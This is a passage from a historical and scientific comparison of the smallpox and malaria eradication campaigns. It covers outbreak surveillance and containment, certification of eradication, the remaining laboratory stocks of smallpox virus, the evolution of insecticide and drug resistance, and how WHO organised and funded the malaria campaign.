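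In the autumn of 1974 cases had become rare enough for workers to search house by house. The searches found most of India's outbreaks, while in Somalia, where smallpox returned in 1977, the public reported nearly half:

| How teams learned of an outbreak | India, 1974–1975 | Somalia, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| House-to-house searches | 1,946 (62%) | 52 (37%) |
| Investigation of known cases | 928 (29%) | 9 (6%) |
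| Reports from the public | 249 (8%) | 67 (48%) |
| Searches of markets and other places | 38 (1%) | 13 (9%) |

Somalia had advertised its reward before it organised house-to-house searches, and young nomads went looking for cases to earn the money.

The Indian teams also had to improve containment. Until the summer of 1974 they usually vaccinated the patient's household and about 30 nearby households, but outbreaks that they considered finished kept spreading. They then began to number the houses and list every resident before vaccinating anyone, because fewer people hid once they were listed. They nailed shut all but one door of the patient's house and hired four guards to watch it in shifts. Other teams searched every house within 8 to 10 kilometres. Some residents accepted vaccination only under coercion.

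Supervisors judged each team by whether new cases appeared more than 20 days after containment began. By then, anyone vaccinated too late to be protected should already have fallen ill. New cases appeared this late in 25 to 30 percent of India's outbreaks in 1974, but in only 5 percent in 1975. India's last case occurred in May 1975.

### Could ring vaccination have succeeded alone?

Some supporters of ring vaccination argued that WHO should stop mass vaccination and put all its resources into finding outbreaks. Henderson disagrees in *Pivotal strategies in smallpox eradication* (2013). He points out that many countries had eliminated smallpox before 1967 by vaccination without any surveillance, using the old, perishable liquid vaccine. The 1966 plan, which he helped to write, called for both mass vaccination and surveillance in every country from the start. He gives most of the credit for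 eradication to the heat-stable vaccine and a supporting role to surveillance-containment.

The countries Henderson cites show that mass vaccination could eliminate smallpox on its own where health services were reasonably good, but not that ring vaccination depended on mass vaccination. Figures on existing immunity are better evidence of that dependence. In 1967 at least half the population of most endemic countries had vaccination scars, and more than three-quarters of people in India, Indonesia and Pakistan were fully or partly immune. Nobody tried ring vaccination in a large, crowded population without such immunity.

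Existing immunity makes outbreaks easier to contain and leaves fewer of them to find. If R0 is 5 and nobody is immune, teams have to prevent more than 80 percent of the infections that each case would otherwise cause. If half of the population is immune, each case would infect 2.5 people, and teams have to prevent more than 60 percent of those infections. If three-quarters are immune, they have to prevent just over 20 percent.

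The African results are hard to attribute to one method because mass vaccination and containment were both in use. Teams in West and Central Africa vaccinated 33 million people in 1969, during the drive to find outbreaks. Northern Nigeria, the most heavily infected area, chose to finish its mass campaign before giving priority to containment, and by the spring of 1969 Nigeria as a whole was reporting only 5 to 16 cases a month.

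Lane emphasises places where smallpox disappeared despite low vaccination coverage. Mali ended transmission with only 51 percent of its people vaccinated, and 7 of Sierra Leone's 13 districts were free of smallpox before mass vaccination was due to begin. Three districts of West Java came closer to an experiment. Bogor relied on surveillance and containment alone, Bandung combined them with mass vaccination, and Tjirebon began with mass vaccination and added containment later. Lane writes that the outcome convinced Indonesian officials that surveillance and containment worked better, but he does not give case counts for each district.

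Researchers have also modelled outbreaks among people with little immunity, mostly because they feared a terrorist attack with smallpox. In *Ring Vaccination and Smallpox Control*, Kretzschmar, van den Hof and colleagues (2004) found that vaccinating direct contacts can be enough if doctors diagnose cases quickly, although the size and length of outbreaks vary greatly. Mass vaccination also ended outbreaks in the simulations reported in *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination*, but it required more vaccinations. Mass vaccination did better in a model by Kaplan and colleagues, but they assumed that investigators would find only half of a patient's contacts and that patients would spread the virus before they had symptoms. Lane objects that neither assumption fits the historical record.

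Ring vaccination alone could probably have cleared thinly populated areas of smallpox, as it did in Foege's first Nigerian villages. The case is much weaker for northern India, where the simpler form of containment failed even though most people had some immunity. Foege (1998) makes a fairly modest claim in *Smallpox eradication in west and central Africa revisited*, calling the strategy "a key element" of eradication.

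### Why malaria cases were harder to find

People who carried malaria parasites without symptoms had no reason to visit a health post, and their neighbours could not tell that they were infected. These carriers were especially common where transmission had been intense.

Malaria teams also couldn't make a useful list of a patient's contacts. A smallpox patient could usually name the person who had infected him, but nobody knows whom a mosquito bit before it bit a malaria patient, or whom it will bite next. Teams could test and treat the people living near a patient and spray their houses, but they had no vaccine to give them.

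To find a malaria infection, a health worker pricked a finger, spread a drop of blood on a glass slide and sent it to a laboratory, where a technician stained it and looked for parasites under a microscope. The patient might wait days or weeks for the result, and the technician could easily miss an infection if there were few parasites in the blood. Workers who visited houses mostly took blood from people who had a fever or had recently had one, so they missed carriers who felt well.

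*P. vivax* was also hard to detect because it can lie dormant in the liver, where blood slides could not reveal it. A person could test negative during a surveillance visit, then relapse months later and infect mosquitoes. Chloroquine cleared parasites from the blood but left the dormant forms alive. Primaquine killed them, but the standard course took two weeks, and the drug can destroy red blood cells in people with a common inherited enzyme deficiency. A smallpox team could be fairly sure that an outbreak was over after six weeks without a new case, but even a year without a case did not provide the same assurance for vivax malaria.

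### The figures for ending spraying

Malaria programmes had to decide when to stop spraying without knowing how many infections they had missed. Nájera and colleagues write that in the mid-1950s many people had experience with DDT, but nobody knew clearly how to organise surveillance that could find the last cases. WHO's Expert Committee at first recommended house visits and reports from health services, with a more intensive search once cases had fallen to "manageable proportions". Campaign managers found this too vague and asked for precise instructions.

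The committee responded with three indicators. The annual parasite incidence, meaning the number of confirmed infections per 1,000 people a year, could not exceed 0.5, later 0.1. The programme also had to examine blood from more than 10 percent of the population in malarious areas each year and find parasites in fewer than 5 percent of the slides.

In a district of 100,000 people, an incidence of 0.5 per 1,000 means 50 confirmed infections. If workers take one slide from each of 10,000 people, at most 0.5 percent of the slides can be positive. The separate limit of 5 percent positive slides would allow 500 infections. The slide limit therefore added nothing once a district had met the other two criteria, provided that all confirmed infections came from those slides.

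The result also depended on whose blood the workers took. Suppose 1 percent of the district's population, or 1,000 people, carry parasites. If the workers examine a random tenth of the population and the microscopists miss nothing, they find 100 infections. The recorded incidence is 1 per 1,000, so spraying continues. If the workers take all their slides in villages near the main road, where only 0.3 percent of people are infected, they find 30. The recorded incidence is 0.3 per 1,000, and the district meets the first version of the criteria although it still has 1,000 carriers.

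The committee insisted that programmes also consider the experience and capacity of their local services, but managers soon treated the figures as thresholds for moving from one phase to the next. This was quicker for managers with national timetables. They could compare a district's figures with the committee's in minutes, but judging whether its surveillance could be trusted required someone who knew the district. Even Sri Lanka, which had been a model for training malariologists, overlooked years of warning signs after it stopped spraying.

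The smallpox programme also used fixed figures, such as the share of villages searched and the 20-day limit for new cases. But its assessors went back to the villages to check the reported figures, and from 1975 a senior epidemiologist investigated every outbreak that exceeded the 20-day limit. Supervisors used the figures to decide where to look for problems, whereas the malaria campaign came to treat meeting its figures as a reason to stop spraying.

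### Certifying that smallpox was gone

Months without a reported case did not prove that smallpox had disappeared. After teams found the last case in Dahomey, now Benin, in September 1969, no West or Central African country reported another for six months. But in March 1970, investigators discovered that smallpox had been circulating in northern Nigeria all along.

WHO therefore required at least two years without a case, under surveillance good enough to have found one, before it would certify a country. Smallpox would go through about 50 rounds of infection in that time, so to remain unnoticed it would have had to infect at least 50 people in succession, nearly all of them with a visible rash, while health workers were looking for it. A longer period without reported cases did not make up for poor surveillance. West and Central Africa had been free of smallpox since 1970, but surveillance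 had deteriorated after American support ended in 1972. In 1976 the countries there had to organise special searches and surveys before WHO could certify them.

Health posts kept registers of rumoured cases for surveillance teams to check. Laboratories tested samples from patients diagnosed with chickenpox in case they actually had smallpox. Teams also looked for people with pockmarks who might have caught smallpox after the supposed last case. In South Asia, surveys in remote areas found only a few small outbreaks that nobody had reported at the time. Pockmarks were less useful in Ethiopia and Somalia, where a milder form of smallpox, variola minor, rarely left lasting facial scars, so teams there had to search repeatedly for active cases.

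In 1978 WHO offered US$1,000 to anyone who reported a smallpox case that it could confirm. Many people reported rashes, but none turned out to be smallpox. The unclaimed reward was useful evidence that no cases remained, because people knew about such offers. In surveys about earlier rewards in India, 70 to 85 percent of people said they had heard of them from a search worker.

Investigators also had to consider whether the virus could survive outside people. Dutch researchers had found live virus in 13-year-old scabs, but field and laboratory studies showed that material in the environment normally stayed infectious for only days or weeks. Another worry was variolation, the old practice of infecting people with material from a smallpox patient to make them immune. Practitioners in Africa and Asia stored such material, but they told investigators that it seldom worked after a year.

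Researchers also looked for an animal host for smallpox and found none. In 1970 they discovered that people could catch monkeypox, a related but separate virus, and concluded that it could not keep spreading from person to person. The worldwide outbreak that began in 2022 proved that conclusion wrong, but smallpox has not returned.

The last person to catch smallpox naturally was an unvaccinated hospital employee in Somalia. According to the CDC, a WHO team led by Jason Weisfeld and Karl Markvart searched and vaccinated around him and confirmed that no cases followed. International commissions of experts visited countries where smallpox had been endemic, examined their records and inspected places where the searches might have been weak. A global commission then reviewed all the evidence.

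In a talk published by the Carnegie Council, Henderson says the programme wanted to know what evidence would satisfy prominent people who still had doubts. It needed to convince them because countries would stop vaccinating once WHO declared eradication. Countries had a good reason to stop, since vaccination could cause serious reactions. But if the declaration was wrong, the virus would spread among people who were no longer immune.

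### The virus in laboratories

In August 1978, ten months after the last natural case, Janet Parker fell ill with smallpox in Birmingham, England. She was a medical photographer who worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory at the city's university. She died in September, and her mother caught the disease but survived. A government inquiry concluded that the virus had come from the laboratory and had probably travelled through a ventilation duct, though other experts dispute the route.

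WHO had already begun persuading laboratories to destroy their smallpox virus or hand it over. Dozens of laboratories held it in the mid-1970s, but by the mid-1980s only CDC in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow acknowledged having it. In 1994 Russia moved the Moscow collection to Vector, a research centre in Siberia.

In 1996 the World Health Assembly recommended destroying these stocks in June 1999. It then postponed this so that researchers could use the virus to develop drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tests. In 2011 it reaffirmed that the stocks should eventually be destroyed, but it discussed the matter again in 2014 and 2019 without setting a date. Those who want to keep the virus argue that researchers may need it if someone releases smallpox from an undeclared stock. Those who want to destroy it answer that the research has achieved its main purposes and that the virus could escape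 from any stock, as the Birmingham infection showed.

Destroying the two official collections would not necessarily destroy every sample. In 2014, workers clearing a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health near Washington found six vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. The CDC grew live virus from two of them. The people responsible for the building had not known the vials were there.

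Advances in DNA synthesis have made it even harder to say what destroying the last copy would mean. Researchers published complete smallpox genomes in the 1990s. In 2018 scientists at the University of Alberta reported making infectious horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered from a company. WHO prohibits anyone from synthesising the complete smallpox genome and bars laboratories other than the two repositories from holding more than a fifth of its DNA. Those rules can make reconstruction harder, but nobody can withdraw the published sequences.

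A WHO advisory group concluded in 2015 that the risk of smallpox returning could never be removed completely, because the virus could be synthesized. Countries stopped routine vaccination long ago, but WHO and several governments still keep emergency supplies of the vaccine.

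## Resistance to insecticides and drugs, and why the smallpox vaccine held

The emergency stocks of smallpox vaccine would probably still work, because the virus never evolved resistance to vaccination in about 180 years. Resistance did emerge to the main insecticide and drug used against malaria. By 1951 some mosquitoes in Greece were surviving DDT, only a few years after malaria teams began to use it, and in 1960 researchers confirmed that some malaria parasites could survive chloroquine.

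### How resistance spreads

In a large population, a few mosquitoes happen to carry a gene that lets them survive the insecticide. Once teams start spraying, the mosquitoes without the gene die sooner and leave fewer offspring. The gene therefore becomes more common with each generation, although spraying does not make any individual mosquito resistant.

Suppose there is one resistant mosquito for every 10,000 susceptible ones, and spraying halves the number of offspring that a susceptible mosquito leaves. The odds that a mosquito is resistant then double every generation:

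| Generation | Resistant mosquitoes per 10,000 susceptible ones | Share of all mosquitoes that are resistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.3% |
| 7 | 128 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9% |
| 13 | 8,192 | 45% |
| 17 | 131,072 | 93% |

The odds are close to even after 13 generations. Malaria mosquitoes can go through ten or more generations a year in a warm climate, so more than nine in ten could be resistant in less than two years.

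Researchers could easily miss the early stages of resistance. By the fifth generation, about one mosquito in 310 escapes the insecticide, so a test of 100 would probably not include a resistant one. Yet in the imaginary village used earlier to explain vectorial capacity, malaria could persist if only one in 400 escaped.

Even a very rare gene at the start delays resistance only a little. If resistant mosquitoes start at 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, they take 20 generations instead of 13 to become as common as the others. The size of their advantage matters much more. If they leave only 10 percent more offspring than the others, they need about 97 generations, or almost ten years, to become as common when starting from 1 in 10,000. The gene also spreads very slowly at first if a mosquito needs two copies of it to survive, because nearly all carriers of a rare gene have only one.

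Resistance can also be partial. DDT had to kill 58 percent of the mosquitoes in the imaginary village after each meal to end transmission. If it killed 90 percent at first but only 65 percent after all the mosquitoes became somewhat resistant, spraying would still succeed. In real programmes, the malariologist Bruce-Chwatt (1970) found in *Global Review of Malaria Control and Eradication by Attack on the Vector*, resistance to DDT was usually moderate, and continued spraying could still be of some value. Resistance to dieldrin, another insecticide, usually made spraying with it useless.

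### Surviving DDT and avoiding it

A mosquito can also escape DDT by spending little or no time on sprayed walls. DDT irritates many mosquitoes, and some fly away before they absorb a lethal dose. Others rest outdoors anyway, as some did in Garki. These mosquitoes are not resistant, since the insecticide would kill them if they stayed in contact with it.

The usual test for insecticide resistance does not detect avoidance. Researchers keep mosquitoes in a tube lined with treated paper for a fixed time and count how many have died a day later. A mosquito that would have left a sprayed wall cannot leave the tube, so it dies and counts as susceptible. A good test result can therefore be misleading, as with *Anopheles aquasalis*, a malaria mosquito in French Guiana. According to *Successes and failures of sixty years of vector control in French Guiana*, its larvae were still susceptible to DDT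 and dieldrin in 1958. But house spraying had affected this species less than it had affected the territory's main malaria mosquito, because *An. aquasalis* tended to rest outdoors and was less inclined to bite people.

Irritation can protect people if it drives mosquitoes out of a house before they bite, but mosquitoes that bite before leaving survive to infect someone else. Bruce-Chwatt blamed the irritant effect for disappointing results in many programmes, though he thought it might have helped in some places where malaria was very unstable.

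Avoidance can evolve too. If a tendency to stay off walls is inherited, mosquitoes that have it will leave more offspring once spraying begins. This is hard to prove, because researchers would need to know how the mosquitoes behaved before the spraying. Researchers in southern Mexico did confirm that mosquitoes were avoiding contact with the insecticide. Nájera and colleagues write that the campaign recognised only after this, in the mid-1960s, that it had "problem areas", meaning places where transmission continued although teams had worked well.

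Malaria teams can switch to a different insecticide when mosquitoes survive DDT. Switching may not help against mosquitoes that avoid walls, since teams would spray the new insecticide on the same walls. They then have to kill larvae in the water or treat people with drugs.

### Insecticide resistance up to 1980

Malaria teams, farmers and householders all used DDT. Nájera and colleagues link the resistance in Greece to this widespread use, which also drove up the price of DDT.

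Insecticide used on farms can select for resistance more strongly than insecticide sprayed in houses. Spraying bedroom walls kills mostly adult females that come indoors, and susceptible mosquitoes that stay outside keep breeding. Insecticide that drains from fields into pools kills larvae of both sexes, including those that would never have entered a house as adults. *Global Status of DDT and Its Alternatives for Use in Vector Control* reports that people long considered agriculture a major cause of DDT resistance because many malaria mosquitoes breed on farmland. On the Pacific coast of Central America, where cotton growers sprayed heavily, the main malaria mosquito became resistant to several insecticides, one after another.

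In Africa, dieldrin failed before DDT did. In 1955 a pilot project in northern Nigeria ran into difficulties because *Anopheles gambiae* had become resistant to dieldrin and a related insecticide, HCH, which experts had considered better than DDT. In *L’éradication du paludisme en Afrique*, Bruce-Chwatt (1973) writes that this resistance later appeared across most of central Africa. DDT resistance had only recently emerged in Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso), Togo and Senegal, and DDT remained moderately effective in much of the continent.

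India's main malaria mosquito, *Anopheles culicifacies*, stayed susceptible for the first 10 or 11 years of general DDT use, according to *Insecticide resistance, its origin & historical purview*. The first report of DDT resistance in this species came from Gujarat in 1959. By the late 1970s, resistance was much more common among Indian malaria mosquitoes. In 109 of 121 tests between 1977 and 1983, DDT killed fewer than half of the mosquitoes.

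By 1970 researchers had recorded resistance to DDT or related insecticides in 26 species of malaria mosquito, 11 of which were resistant to both DDT and dieldrin. These numbers do not measure how much of the sprayed area was affected, because researchers counted a species as soon as they found resistance in one place.

### Chloroquine and medicated salt

In the late 1950s, doctors in Venezuela and Thailand reported that chloroquine was failing to cure some malaria patients. Researchers confirmed resistance in 1960, but Nájera and colleagues write that the campaign still did not treat it as especially important, because its leaders still hoped to end transmission by spraying.

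Chloroquine-resistant parasites spread through South-East Asia during the 1960s. Researchers first detected them in India in 1973, in Assam, according to India Environment Portal's *Back with a vengeance*. That same year, Bruce-Chwatt wrote that nobody had confirmed chloroquine resistance in Africa. Doctors reported resistant infections in travellers from Kenya and Tanzania in 1978, and resistance spread across most of tropical Africa over the next decade. Genetic studies later traced it mainly to parasites from South-East Asia rather than to separate evolution in Africa.

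Some researchers suspect that malaria programmes contributed to chloroquine resistance by putting the drug in salt. Mário Pinotti, a Brazilian health official, introduced medicated salt in the early 1950s. Antimalarial drugs leave the body quickly, so protecting everyone with tablets meant handing them out every week or two for a long time. With medicated salt, people took the drug daily without a visit from a health worker.

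People eat different amounts of salt, and many would have taken too little chloroquine from treated salt to clear an infection. A low dose can kill the most susceptible parasites while partly resistant ones survive and multiply. The salt also reached people who already had very large numbers of parasites in their blood, any of which might have carried a mutation that helped it survive the drug.

Programmes used medicated salt in parts of South America and, in the early 1960s, in Cambodia near the Thai border. Both regions were early centres of chloroquine resistance, so it is reasonable to suspect that the salt contributed. The evidence is weaker for South-East Asia, because chloroquine was already failing in Thailand before the Cambodian project began. Patients were also taking chloroquine as an ordinary treatment, often without finishing the course, and that alone could have selected for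 resistance.

Kennedy and Read (2017), in *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, offer a way to separate the origin of resistance from its spread. Giving a drug before infection can make resistance less likely to arise, because the parasites never become numerous. But if resistant parasites are already circulating, the same policy can help them spread, because they can infect people whom the drug protects against other strains. Medicated salt in Cambodia could well have helped resistant parasites spread, but there is much less reason to think that it created resistance there.

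Other mass treatment probably contributed to resistance. Some African pilot projects of the 1950s gave antimalarial drugs to whole populations, and by the mid-1960s many countries in tropical Africa had reported resistance to pyrimethamine and proguanil, two of the drugs then in use. In the 1970s Brazil and Indonesia encouraged people to settle in their forests. Huge malaria outbreaks followed, and Nájera and colleagues write that the settlers' heavy trade in antimalarial drugs of every kind helped resistance spread.

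### Why the smallpox vaccine held

Microbes evolve resistance to most new drugs fairly soon. Within six years of penicillin's introduction, it no longer worked against most of the *Staphylococcus aureus* bacteria collected in British hospitals. Vaccines usually keep working for decades, although any microbe that can get past them also gains a great advantage. Kennedy and Read attribute most of this difference to vaccines acting early and against many targets.

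Patients usually take a drug after they fall ill, when the microbe has already multiplied. Suppose one microbe in a million has a mutation that protects it. A patient with a billion microbes has about 1,000 protected ones. If a vaccine stops the infection while there are only 1,000 microbes, the chance that even one of them is protected is about 1 in 1,000. Experiments have shown large reductions of this kind, such as a drop of at least a thousandfold in the amount of virus in monkeys vaccinated against measles.

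Early action also removes the advantage of slight resistance. In a patient who starts treatment late, a slightly resistant strain may survive a few days longer than the others and infect more people in that time. It can then acquire mutations that make it more resistant. If the immune system clears the infection before the patient becomes infectious, a few extra days of survival may not help the strain spread at all.

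The immune system also attacks a microbe in many places, whereas a drug often blocks one step in its chemistry. Researchers found about 100 different antibodies against the tetanus toxin in people who had received a booster, and these differed from person to person. If one microbe in a million can evade a given antibody, and each evasion requires a separate mutation, only one in a trillion can evade two. A mutant that got past all of one person's antibodies would meet a different set in the next person.

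Laboratory work supports this part of the explanation. Measles and polio viruses readily escape a single type of antibody, yet neither has escaped its vaccine.

The smallpox vaccine had both advantages. Vaccinia is a whole live virus, and many of its proteins are very similar to those of variola, so it prepared the immune system to attack variola at many points. Most people received the vaccine long before they met the virus. Even when teams vaccinated someone shortly after exposure, the vaccine took effect before that person was likely to infect others. Vaccinated people sometimes caught smallpox because their vaccine was weak or their protection had faded, but no strain emerged that could spread among people with good immunity.

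DDT and chloroquine had neither advantage. DDT acts on one part of the mosquito's nerves, and malaria teams used it against large breeding populations. Doctors mostly gave chloroquine to patients whose parasites had already multiplied.

The biologist Angela McLean has suggested another reason, which Kennedy and Read discuss. Vaccines against smallpox, measles and polio imitate the immunity that people acquire from the diseases, and the viruses had not evolved to overcome that immunity in thousands of years. Kennedy and Read do not dispute the history, but they think it does not explain why the immunity was so hard to evade.

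Vaccines may also have a good record partly because researchers have succeeded in making them mainly against microbes that change little. HIV and malaria parasites vary a great deal, and vaccines against them have been very hard to develop. Kennedy and Read acknowledge this possibility, though they think their two mechanisms could explain that pattern too. Either way, the smallpox virus could not evade its vaccine.

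### Vaccines that evolution has weakened

The known exceptions fit the theory fairly well, because each vaccine lacked at least one of the two advantages:

| Disease | Weakness of the vaccine | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Marek's disease, in chickens | It prevented illness but allowed the virus to multiply and spread | The virus undermined two successive generations of vaccine |
| Hepatitis B | Immunity depends almost entirely on one site of nine amino acids, the building blocks of proteins | Single mutations allow the virus to escape |
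| Whooping cough | Newer vaccines have few targets and may not prevent infection | Bacteria that do not make one of the targets became more common |
| Pneumococcal disease | The vaccine directs immunity at the bacterium's outer capsule | One targeted strain exchanged genes with an untargeted one and escaped |

Evolution did not make these vaccines worthless. Kennedy and Read note that they went on producing substantial health benefits after resistance first appeared.

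Their theory leaves out some of the ways vaccines lose their effect. It does not cover influenza, whose virus changes constantly even without vaccination, or cases in which a vaccine suppresses the strains it targets and other strains replace them.

COVID-19 is a later example. Kennedy and Read (2020), in *Monitor for COVID-19 vaccine resistance evolution during clinical trials*, argued that samples from the trials could show how likely the virus was to evolve resistance to each vaccine. Most of the widely used vaccines outside China contained a single viral protein or caused the body to make one, and they did not reliably prevent infection, so the theory would have predicted resistance. From late 2021, the Omicron variant infected large numbers of vaccinated people, though the vaccines still prevented much of the severe illness.

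### The argument for hurrying

The planners of the malaria campaign expected resistance. In 1955 supporters of eradication argued that the world should act before DDT stopped working. Controlling malaria would mean spraying indefinitely, and mosquitoes would eventually become resistant. If an intense campaign ended malaria within a few years, teams could stop spraying and later resistance would matter much less.

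This reasoning influenced the timetable. *Epidemiologic Examination of the Strategy of Malaria Eradication* (Scholtens, Kaiser and Langmuir, 1972) attributes the goal of finishing in five to ten years to the dramatic effects of DDT and the fear of resistance. India began a control programme in 1953 and turned it into an eradication programme in 1958, partly because of the same fear, according to *Malaria resurgence in India* (Sharma and Mehrotra, 1986).

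Politics added to the urgency. The historian Marcos Cueto connects the campaign in Mexico with Cold War anxiety about communism, and argues that the political climate allowed doctors to impose eradication as the accepted strategy. Arguin (2008), reviewing Cueto's book in *Cold War, Deadly Fevers*, finds this approach useful on the whole but thinks Cueto sometimes takes it too far.

Supporters of eradication were right that control with a single insecticide would keep selecting for resistance, but a short campaign could also produce it. If mosquitoes go through ten generations a year, four years of spraying cover about 40 generations. Resistant mosquitoes that started at 1 in 10,000 would become the majority in that time if their advantage exceeded about 26 percent per generation. Spraying every house tends to increase that advantage, because it leaves no unsprayed houses where susceptible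 mosquitoes could survive and breed.

Some countries had enough time. Greece eliminated malaria even though it was the first country to report DDT resistance. India's main malaria mosquito remained susceptible to DDT for about a decade, and by 1964 the programme had cleared malaria from 88 percent of the area. Outbreaks began in 1965, and Sharma and Mehrotra write that the programme could not contain them because it was short of DDT.

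In northern Nigeria, however, dieldrin was already failing in the year the Assembly approved the campaign. DDT worked for longer there but did not end transmission in the savanna either, so a faster campaign could not have helped.

The argument for speed therefore depended on finishing. If a country had to resume spraying after an outbreak, its mosquitoes had already been under selection for years, so it needed new insecticides or other methods, which the campaign had made less likely to be available. According to Nájera and colleagues, the campaign's leaders assumed that further research was unnecessary, and support for research and for training malaria specialists shrank as the disease seemed to disappear. A large programme to find new drugs began only in the second half of the 1960s, when the US army was facing resistant malaria in Vietnam.

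### Did resistance defeat the malaria campaign?

For decades, people have blamed resistance for the failure of the campaign to eradicate malaria. Time ran an article headlined *Resistant mosquitoes are defying DDT and infecting millions*. Specialists have made similar claims. *Short History of Malaria and Its Eradication in Italy* says that resistance to DDT and chloroquine affected the campaign so heavily that malaria returned to many areas. Bruce-Chwatt, who reviewed results from 12 zones covering most of the malarious world, concluded in 1970 that resistance was "often, but not always, the major obstacle" to eradication.

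*From malaria control to eradication* (2017) says that malaria resurged because countries failed to sustain their programmes, and that resistance grew after WHO gave up its eradication goal in 1969. That order is roughly right for chloroquine in India and Africa, but less accurate for insecticides, to which 26 species were already resistant by 1970.

The Assembly's 1969 resolution does not settle the matter, because it does not give the number of people who lived where resistance was the obstacle to eradication.

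Population figures at least limit how much of the campaign's shortfall can be explained by resistance defeating eradication programmes, because many people lived where there was no programme. According to Bruce-Chwatt, 1,830 million people lived in malarious countries for which information was available at the end of 1971. Of these, 730 million lived in areas declared free of the disease, and another 620 million in areas with eradication programmes at various stages. The remaining 480 million, more than two-thirds of them in Africa, had no eradication programme. They made up 44 percent of the 1,100 million people whom the campaign had not yet freed of malaria.

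Resistance could still have discouraged governments from starting an eradication campaign, as the Nigerian experience with dieldrin may have done. But the African pilot projects had problems besides mosquitoes that rested outdoors. Mud walls absorbed the insecticide, so teams had to spray heavily at least every six months, and they missed some houses. Transmission stopped completely only in a few forest areas in Liberia, southern Cameroon and Uganda.

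Even when a pilot project succeeded, WHO often could not extend it to the rest of the country because there were too few clinics and trained staff. Bruce-Chwatt calls resistance the most serious technical problem in Africa, but he also says that even a programme free of technical problems would fail without adequate organisation and money. His two reviews therefore support the popular claim less than his remark about the "major obstacle" suggests.

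Even among the 620 million people living in areas with programmes, resistance was one problem among several. India's outbreaks spread because there was not enough DDT. *Analysis of Historical Trends and Recent Elimination of Malaria from Sri Lanka* attributes that country's epidemic of 1967–1968 to relaxed control after the authorities had disbanded many spray teams. The popular claim about resistance is more convincing for Central America's cotton areas, where mosquitoes became resistant to one insecticide after another.

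*Essential guidance on malaria elimination in its history* (Baird, 2019) reports that, in a review of 75 malaria resurgences, 24 resulted directly from resistance to insecticides or drugs, while 68 occurred where control programmes had weakened, mostly for lack of money. At least 17 resurgences therefore involved both. A weakened programme may spray late or incompletely, and resistance then makes the remaining spraying less effective.

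These figures make it hard to argue that resistance was the usual cause when malaria returned. But they do not measure how much of the campaign's shortfall resistance caused, because they include resurgences from long before and long after the campaign and leave out places where malaria never went away.

Baird thinks resistance probably discouraged scientists and donors by 1969, especially as the campaign relied so heavily on DDT and chloroquine and had neglected research into alternatives. But he suspects disappointment did more damage. People had expected complete eradication within a few years, so even India's enormous reduction in malaria came to look like a defeat.

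An insecticide to which mosquitoes never became resistant would have helped in Central America and perhaps given India more time. But it would not have ended malaria in the African savanna, since transmission continued in Garki even though the mosquitoes there were not resistant.

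## How the campaigns were run, paid for and corrected

The leaders of the malaria campaign were slow to notice mosquitoes that survived or avoided DDT, and they had given up the alternatives, so these mosquitoes did more harm than they otherwise would have. WHO's Expert Committee on Malaria designed the campaign in 1956 on the assumption that science had already supplied everything necessary and that countries only had to carry out the plan exactly.

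### A separate service with a single method

The committee thought ordinary government bureaucracy would hold the work back, so it told each country to create an autonomous malaria service with its own staff and no other duties. According to *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, the service in most countries bypassed the health authorities and reported to a national council and then to the head of state. In some countries it had more employees than all the government's other health programmes combined.

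A separate malaria service made some sense, because clinic staff did not normally go from house to house and the campaign needed a large workforce that did little else. But malaria workers usually earned more than other health workers, who resented them, and the two groups had little contact.

WHO also prescribed how the services should work. Henderson describes a standard manual with the same job descriptions for every country and even a list of charts to hang on each office wall. Countries received international money only if they accepted both the goal and the method. The campaign's leaders had dropped older measures such as draining marshes and, according to Nájera and colleagues, came to treat those measures as a threat to eradication.

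Until then, malariologists had been field scientists who studied local problems and advised the authorities. Now they had to manage thousands of sprayers. WHO opened centres to train new malariologists, preferably young ones, because the campaign's leaders feared that experienced ones would keep changing the plan to suit local conditions. One critic, Jeffery, later complained that the science of malaria control had been reduced to knowing how to deliver "2 grams of something to every square metre" of wall.

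Fred Soper's success in Brazil had encouraged this approach. He had cleared the country of an African mosquito with strict discipline and no malariologist on his staff. But that mosquito was a recent arrival, and in the dry season it bred mainly in isolated pools in riverbeds, where his teams could find it. Most countries in the malaria campaign faced native mosquitoes that were much better established.

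In the early 1950s Soper went to Mexico to persuade the health ministry to join. Wilbur Downs, who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's malaria work there, warned the meeting about the habits of the main mosquitoes and said that the clay in adobe walls absorbed DDT and broke it down. By Downs's account, Soper put both hands around Downs's neck, shook him and told him that such talk was holding up eradication around the world. Downs's superiors soon closed his research project.

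### Ten years to recognise a problem

Events in Mexico confirmed Downs's warning. By 1960 the country's programme had almost eliminated malaria along the Gulf coast, but transmission continued in many places on the Pacific side. Malagón reports in *Malaria eradication in Mexico* that staff there began to speak of "problem areas" in 1961. The campaign's international leaders did not accept that such areas existed until the mid-1960s, more than ten years after Downs's warning.

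Mexican officials also could not measure progress well. Before the campaign they estimated up to 2.5 million malaria cases a year by counting about 25,000 deaths and assuming 100 cases for each. Many of those deaths had no medical diagnosis, and village clerks had recorded whatever cause the relatives gave. During the campaign, staff published no regular studies of how many mosquitoes carried the parasite, although these would have revealed transmission from the symptomless carriers whom blood tests missed.

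The timetable made matters worse. WHO had said five years would be enough, and Latin American governments had agreed to pay for five. In 1960 no country on the Latin American mainland was free of malaria. Malagón writes that demoralised workers then became careless, which allowed malaria to spread again from the problem areas.

By 1962 WHO had also recognised that in many countries the ordinary health services were too weak to take over in the last phase, and the malaria services had done little to strengthen them. The "pre-eradication programme" begun that year was meant to change this while countries prepared to spray, but it achieved little. It had no minimum standard to aim for, and governments went on building health services mainly for financial and political reasons.

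### Who paid for the malaria campaign

Malaria quickly became WHO's largest activity. It took 35 percent of the organisation's available funds between 1955 and 1958, and the number of malaria posts rose from 84 to 577 between 1955 and 1960. The Assembly had created a special account for voluntary contributions, and the United States supplied more than 85 percent of it. The American contributions stopped in 1963.

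Nájera and colleagues write that this considerably reduced WHO's capacity to give technical help. But WHO replaced the money from its regular budget, so its total malaria spending hardly changed for several years:

| Year | Special account | WHO regular budget | UNICEF and other international funds | Total (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 9.3 | 13.7 |
| 1963 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 13.2 |
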